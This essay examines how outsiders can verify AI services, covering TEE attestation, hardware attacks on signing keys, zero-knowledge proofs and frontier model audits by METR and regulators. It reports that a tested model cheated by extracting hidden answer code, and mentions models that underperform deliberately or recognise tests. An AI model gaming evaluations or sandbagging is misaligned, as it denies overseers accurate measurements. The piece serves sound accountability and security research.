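Suppose an attacker has secretly broken into one of 1,000 servers. Without these measures, the attacker could send all of a particular journalist's requests to that server, but with them, each of the journalist's sessions has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it if Meta's software chooses at random. To be reasonably sure of catching a session, the attacker would have to break into most of the servers, which is harder to hide. The system applies the same principle to the glasses. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI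 glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they refuse to connect if the check fails.

However, WhatsApp's own app checks the server, and that app's code is closed. A user who suspects Meta of weakening the server has little reason to trust Meta's app to report it.

### A valid statement about a compromised server

Meta hired Trail of Bits to audit Private Processing before the launch. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, according to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. In the most instructive cases, a user's phone would have received a valid statement from a server that was no longer safe.

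Two servers with the same measurement can behave differently, because a measurement covers only certain files at a certain moment. A running program may also read settings from a file that the processor has not hashed, and those settings may change what the program does.

Trail of Bits described four of the flaws in detail:

| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the processor had taken the hash | Made the system run extra code that copied users' messages | The system now restricts what the settings can contain and rejects dangerous ones |
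| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invented a device with access to protected memory | A new start-up program checks the tables, and tampering changes the measurement |
| The app believed what the processor's built-in software reported about its own security updates | Passed off an old, vulnerable version as an updated one | The app checks the version against a certificate signed by the chip maker, AMD |
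| The signed statement contained nothing to show that it was new | Broken into one server once, then reused its statement and keys on a fake server indefinitely | Each statement includes a random number from the phone's current connection |

Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as low severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each.

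Trail of Bits concluded that trusted execution environments can support private AI features, and that the flaws it found came from how Meta used the technology rather than from the idea itself. That seems fair, but the firm also expects other companies to make the same mistakes. An ordinary user can't notice them, because the check on the phone succeeds either way. Trail of Bits could find them because Meta let it examine the system closely.

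Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward reproducible system images but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Without it, a matching entry in Cloudflare's log shows that the server runs an image Meta has registered, but not which source code Meta built the image from.

### What Venice's attestation leaves out

Smaller companies have gaps too. The programmer Juraj Bednar wrote a tool that connects other programs to the encrypted service of Venice, a company that sells access to many AI models. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describes what an examination of that service found in August.

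The user's computer encrypts each prompt, and Venice's own network can't read it. But the encryption ends at a gateway run by another company, Phala, and not at the machine with the model. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, decrypts the prompt and passes it on over a new encrypted connection. Bednar confirmed that it checks the next machine's attestation, but found several weaknesses:

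- The gateway assembles part of its software each time it starts. The measurement doesn't pin down the exact code that results.
- Somebody may be able to give themselves administrator access to the gateway, and the signed statement wouldn't reveal whether they had.
- The measured settings allow public logs and error messages that could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway records the result of its check on the next machine, but doesn't reliably stop if the check fails.
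- The attestation covers neither the software that runs the model nor the weights.

Because of the last gap, a Venice customer can't tell from the attestation which model is answering. Bednar still considers the service much better than relying on a provider's promise not to keep records, because customers can verify at least part of the path. The researcher Andrew Miller runs a public site that tests about twenty such services every day and compares what they claim with what their attestations cover. His report on Venice also found that the attestation covered only parts of the system.

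People who don't want to rely on an attested service can run an open-weight model on their own computer. Bednar estimates that a suitable pair of small machines costs about $10,000, or about $460 a month over two years, including electricity. A user would have to process more than half a billion tokens a month to recover that cost at the prices of a cheap online service. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider AI features that run entirely on the user's device less worrying than those that use a company's server.

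### What if somebody attacks the hardware?

Every one of these checks relies on a secret key that only the genuine hardware can use. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on widely used processors, all of which required physical access to the server:

| Attack | Researchers | What they showed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and partners | They could read and change protected memory on an Intel system and defeat attestation on an AMD system | About $50 |
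| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | They could extract a key that signs statements for Intel's SGX, the technology Signal uses | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a partner | They could attack newer Intel and AMD servers, extract signing keys from Intel's and undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips | Under $1,000 |

Anyone with such a signing key can produce a valid statement for any measurement, including that of a program they aren't running. They could sign the measurement of Tinfoil's or Confer's official release while running the service on an unprotected computer, where they could read every chat. The user's device would check the signature, find the measurement in the log and connect. Reproducible builds and transparency logs wouldn't expose the deception, because they don't show which program the computer is running.

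Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside the threats these products are supposed to withstand. Nvidia pointed to the physical security of data centres as added protection. These replies are reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre and worries about hackers on the internet. They're much less reassuring for a user who wants to check the operator, because an operator with its own data centre has all the physical access it needs for such an attack.

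The danger is smaller when one company runs the service and another owns the machines, since the two would have to cooperate or one would have to deceive the other. An operator can also restrict which processors its system trusts. After Trail of Bits raised this problem in its audit, Meta added more controls of this kind and began publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. A key stolen from any other computer should then be useless, though a key from one of Meta's own machines would still work.

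Encryption doesn't cover all the hardware. Meta acknowledges that its Nvidia chips don't encrypt their own memory, and that chips of that generation exchange data over unencrypted links when several share a large model. To protect this data, the company relies partly on the speed of the links and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. It is considering newer chips that can encrypt the links.

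Users also have to trust the chip makers not to sign false statements on purpose. Bednar thinks Intel would never help a small provider cheat, because discovery would ruin Intel's reputation. That is convincing for an ordinary business deal, but a government might be able to order a chip maker to help, just as a 2018 Australian law lets the government there demand help from software companies.

### Certifying a build without repeating it

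Attestation can also help with the step from source code to binary. A reproducible build convinces outsiders only if some of them repeat it, which takes work and requires the source to be public. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose an alternative in which hardware vouches for a single build. The researchers, from the University of Cambridge and the Johannes Kepler University of Linz, describe the process as follows:

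1. A virtual machine with a public system image starts in a trusted execution environment, on a server that may belong to somebody untrustworthy.
2. It downloads the source code and build instructions and records their hash.
3. It builds the program inside a sandbox, a closed-off area within the virtual machine.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that names the system image, the hash of the source and the finished binary. The certificate also goes into a public transparency log.
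5. Anyone who receives the binary can check the certificate within moments, without building anything.

The sandbox is necessary because building a program means running instructions that come with its source code. The hardware measures the virtual machine only at startup, so if malicious build instructions later took over the machine, they could swap the binary before the hardware signed the certificate.

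In the researchers' tests, the method added 42 seconds at the start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stronger sandbox. It worked on large programs such as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, and on software that developers have found hard to build reproducibly. It could help against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders altered updates on the build server without changing the source code.

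The method also works for closed software. An auditor could read a company's private code and publish its hash. Customers could then use the certificate to confirm that their binary came from the code the auditor read, without seeing the code themselves.

In return, they have to trust the hardware, with the weaknesses described above. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers and comparing the results. If all the binaries match, the result is sound as long as at least one manufacturer's hardware is. But the comparison wouldn't expose a dishonest compiler like Ken Thompson's if every build used it.

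Attestation could in principle extend to training. A certificate could contain the hashes of the data, the training program and the resulting weights. Nobody would have to repeat the run to check it, so rounding differences between chips would no longer matter. But a large run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the protected system would have to include all of them and the connections between them.

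### Proving an answer without trusting the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, reveals nothing useful about them but prevents the provider from switching to others later. With each answer, the provider sends a mathematical proof that it got the answer by running the committed weights on the user's question. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

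To produce the proof, the provider's software turns the model's calculations into a very large system of equations and shows that the computed values satisfy it. Even with physical access to the server, a provider that used a cheaper model could not make a valid proof unless it could solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider practically impossible.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo introduced zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly computed one pass over a text. A GPU can do that computation in about a second or less, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check.

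In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported that generating a proof took about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 400-token answer would take 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours. The largest models have more than a hundred times as many weights, although many of them use only some of their weights for each token.

A provider could reduce the work of proving its answers by committing to all of them and then proving only a random sample, much like the spot checks in the previous section. This would give little protection to a person who received a single false answer.

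Proofs of this kind also usually require whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to serve a slightly rounded version of the model or prove something about a version it doesn't serve. Unlike Confer's method, they also don't keep the conversation private, because the provider has to read the question to produce the answer and its proof.

### What a hash of secret weights tells the user

Attestation mainly supports the third of the four claims, that the running system is the one that was shipped. With a public log and servers that can't recognise individual users, it also supports the fourth, that everyone gets the same system. The log needs strict rules on this, because a company could register two versions and serve them to different people. Outsiders would see both entries but might not know who was getting which version.

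As with Signal's enclaves, attestation needs a reproducible or attestable build to support the second claim, that what was shipped came from what was published. It doesn't support the first claim, as the bugs in Signal's contact discovery program showed.

Attestation is more useful for checking a promise about privacy than one about safety. Confer promises that nobody else can read a user's chats, which depends on ordinary software that experts can review. If a service promises that its model won't help someone build a weapon, the measured file is a set of weights, and experts can't predict the model's behaviour by reading them.

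Closed weights make this worse. Meta says its transparency system covers model weights as well as binaries. Suppose the log contains a 64-character hash for the weights behind Incognito Chat. If the phone confirms that hash today and again next month, the user knows that Meta hasn't replaced the weights in between. Two users can also compare hashes to confirm that they have the same model. These facts are useful, and no statistical test of a closed service can establish them as firmly.

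The hash of a model file doesn't reveal how large the model is, what data it learned from or whether it has a backdoor. It looks just as random for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. If the model is open-weight, anyone can use the hash to find the matching file and test it. Only the owner of a secret model has the file, so the hash identifies a model that outsiders can't test.

The weights are also only part of the deployed system. If the measurement had covered xAI's server code and Grok's standing instructions, the change that revived outdated instructions in July 2025 would have produced a new hash, and outsiders would at least have known that something had changed. But a company that updates its chatbot several times a day would produce a long list of hashes that outsiders couldn't interpret. Some inputs can't have a fixed hash, such as web pages the model reads during a search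 or notes it keeps about a particular user.

A hash of secret weights is much more informative if an independent auditor has tested the model and published the results with the hash. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. They still have to decide whether to trust the auditor's methods, but that is easier than trusting a company's description of a file nobody else has seen.

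## Can auditors verify a closed model without publishing it?

Signal loses little by publishing its code because the secrecy of a message depends on the users' keys, not on how the program works. Someone who has read all the code still can't decrypt a message without the recipient's key. An AI developer has no such key to hold back, because the weights are the product and anyone who has the file has the model.

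A rival that obtained the weights of a leading model could sell the same service without paying for the training. Criminals could use the model unsupervised, because a company can filter requests and close suspicious accounts only when the model runs on its own servers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, makes this point about stolen weights, and it applies equally to weights downloaded legally. People who have the weights can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that regrets releasing the weights can't recall the copies.

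People who favour release reply that critics should compare the danger with what a criminal could already do using a search engine or an existing open-weight model. They add that secrecy lets a few companies decide who may study a technology that affects everyone. Secrecy may not prevent theft of the weights either. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading developers.

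The comparison with existing models is convincing when a new model is about as capable as public ones, but less convincing for the most capable closed models, which have no public equivalent. Those are the models outsiders most need to check, so it matters whether a few auditors can examine them on everyone's behalf.

### What can a developer show an auditor?

The simplest kind of audit is a "black-box" one, in which the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. Developers can offer much more than that:

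| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The public service | See how the whole system answers, including its filters |
| The model with filters off, or with its raw reasoning visible | Find out what it could do if the safeguards failed |
| Activations | Look for signs of a hidden goal, or that the model recognises a test |
| Weights | Search systematically for dangerous inputs and train the model further |
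| Training data and logs | Trace a behaviour to its source and look for training the company didn't mention |
| Staff and internal documents | Compare the company's written rules with what people there actually do |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers. An auditor who tries thousands of prompts to get past a model's refusals may find none that works and still have missed one. With access to the weights, the auditor can run a program that repeatedly calculates which small change to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, then makes that change. The auditor can also train the model further to reveal abilities it doesn't show in conversation. In the 2025 game about deliberate underperformance, such training was the only reliable way to restore the cheating models' full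 ability.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler method, questioning the system and examining its answers, as the minimum for any audit. This gives concrete evidence about the particular system, and auditors can do it whatever is inside the model. But a company can recognise an auditor's account and a model may recognise a test, so the paper goes too far in considering the results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. It is right that an auditor who has only the weights learns little about the filters and tools around them. A thorough audit needs both access to the weights and the ability to question the system.

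Developers can have a model audited without sending out a copy of its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, as financial advisers do when they examine a firm a client may buy. The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easy to misread if it doesn't say how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

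| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of the model, plus some internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
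| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the cost estimates as highly uncertain. It recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The first level was already feasible when the paper came out, and the paper projected that the second would become feasible in early to mid-2026. According to the paper, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if developers and others soon invested heavily in the methods.

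At the first level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the second, they gather most of their evidence themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the third and fourth levels aim to catch a company that lies. Verification in the strict sense, where the evidence doesn't depend on the company's word, therefore begins at the third level, which nobody has reached. The fourth level borrows from arms control because, according to the paper, rival countries such as the United States and China might one day use it to check each other's AI.

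Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work and influence if auditing became standard. The levels are still useful, because their descriptions cover what an auditor can't detect as plainly as what an auditor can.

### What METR could and couldn't check

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models before release and describes the access it had. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could question the final model and a "railfree" version and see the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary.

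METR tried to measure how long the software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete were, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Tests of Anthropic's models that year also had limits. Claude Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR (2026) couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) had ten business days to question Claude Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its own policies, or to assess the model's alignment.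 Someone told only that METR evaluated the model might assume it had done both.

METR has sometimes had deeper access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Access to internal models matters because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before the public does.

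In August, METR began to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

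Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

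The access did reveal something that questioning a model could not have. Anthropic's public risk report that August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

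METR then published its disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an auditor can depend on a company for access and still contradict it in public.

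### Is the audited model the one people use?

METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) notes that a later report calls the tested version "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept working on the model afterwards. Auditors have to start before a release to influence it, but the public then needs some evidence that later changes didn't invalidate their findings.

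After an audit, the system around a model can change even if the weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift. For example, a company might loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times.

The paper also warns against auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved model. Developers usually have many versions at once, including research models, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly report that the main chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier system that the company's engineers use every day.

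At the second assurance level, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model the company serves. Like the tests of open-weight services, this comparison could miss a switch between closely related versions. At the third level, software would monitor the company's systems continuously, and a certificate would become invalid when something important changed. But at the end of 2025, the paper found that assessments covered systems at only one point in time, and that companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them.

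### Running the audit in an enclave

Hardware could connect the audited model to the one people use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside a trusted execution environment. This would also settle a standoff between the two sides. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In outline, the method works like this:

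1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The program starts in a trusted execution environment, and both sides check its measurement.
3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the program can read them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and calculates the score. The hardware signs a statement that connects the score to the hashes of the weights and the questions.
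5. If the developer later runs its public service in a similar environment, users' devices can check that it has loaded weights with the same hash.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the idea to systems that assess funding applications. It points out that outsiders can confirm which model took which test and that nobody altered the result, so they no longer have to trust the audit organisation's staff or computers.

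The last step is the most valuable because it would connect the hash of a secret model to a test result. But it works only if the developer also runs its public service on attested hardware. The method also suits automatic tests better than investigations, because the agreed program submits only the questions it contains and can't follow up on a strange answer as a human auditor can.

Researchers exposed weaknesses in the hardware in 2025, so the test shouldn't run on a machine in the developer's own building. Experience with large models is also limited. *Attestable Audits* tested its prototype on Llama 3.1, whose weights are already public. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a comparable arrangement on Nvidia's H100 chips, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that they had used it only for small systems that weren't in public use.

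### Proving facts about secret data

A developer could also answer an auditor's question with a mathematical proof, so that nobody has to trust a chip maker. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a two-stage method called ZkAudit.

In the first stage, the developer publishes hashes of its training data and final weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training on this data produced these weights. In the second stage, an auditor sends a question as a function *F*(data, weights), a program that calculates an answer from the data and weights. The developer runs it privately and publishes the answer with a second proof, which shows that the developer ran the function correctly and used the data and weights it committed to in the first stage.

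Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. The function could search the data for passages from the book and return "yes" or "no". She would learn nothing else about the data, and the company couldn't lie without breaking the cryptography.

The developer must be able to refuse some audit functions, since one could return the model's weights, but a company with something to hide could use the same excuse. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected), which many developers keep secret. It doesn't protect against poisoned data either. If an attacker had slipped 250 harmful documents into the training set, the proof would still correctly confirm that the company had trained on that set.

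The biggest obstacle is scale. The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with a chatbot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training takes far longer, often involves random choices and is orders of magnitude more complex.

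Even proofs of answers are too slow for a realistic safety test. At the speed Polyhedra reported for its small Llama model, proving 1,000 answers of 400 tokens each would take nearly two years, unless several machines shared the work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

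*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only the cryptography and be able to recheck the evidence later. It recommends random checks for a constant stream of requests, and trusted hardware where the parties are willing to rely on the manufacturer. Of the two approaches to keeping weights secret, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware, only trusted hardware is close to practical for today's large language models.

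### What governments now ask for

Even an auditor with good methods needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model, unless the law grants access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

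The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. It may ask for access through an API, the channel programmers use to send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, though "other technical means" could plausibly include them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No private auditor has comparable leverage. But the Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn their conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

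*Frontier AI Auditing* favors having private auditors do most of the work of examining companies, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Public bodies would set the standards and punish negligence, roughly as they do in financial auditing. The Commission's power to appoint outside experts could make up for a shortage of its own specialists, but only if enough qualified experts are independent of the companies.

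The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists these as internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

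In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring their outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to check. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

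The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to judge controls that the firm had helped design, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Mascellino's description of the four layers mentions no right for auditors to see particular evidence, and in it their reports go to the board rather than the public. Two companies could therefore undergo very different audits and both meet the commitment.

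### How independent are the auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It proposes that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At its third level, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. It also recommends that a public body supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

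METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. But AI companies give it free use of their models, as METR acknowledges, and it can't do the work if they stop cooperating. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if no company asks for a kinder report.

Signal's log of public keys depends on outside auditors too. The arrangements differ in more than who pays:

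| Auditor | Payment | What the auditor can examine | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's key log: Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits | Trail of Bits works unpaid | Every change to the log, in scrambled form | Signatures that users' apps can check |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | No fee, but free use of models | Selected internal data, documents and staff | A report without most of the key evidence |
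| European Commission | Public money | Documents, the model through an API, source code | Findings that don't reveal trade secrets |
| Auditors under the US accord | Not specified, but presumably the company | Not specified | No public report promised |

Signal runs one of the three auditors itself, so its auditing isn't fully independent. But its auditors have a much easier job than someone auditing an AI company, because a program can determine with certainty whether somebody has rewritten the log. An AI company's auditor has to judge whether the company tested for the right dangers and whether its safeguards are good enough, and two competent auditors may reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

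If Trail of Bits, one of Signal's auditors, objected and stopped signing, automatic verification would fail in users' apps within about a week, even if Signal disagreed. By contrast, when METR concluded that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, it could only publish a review that Anthropic had the right to redact.
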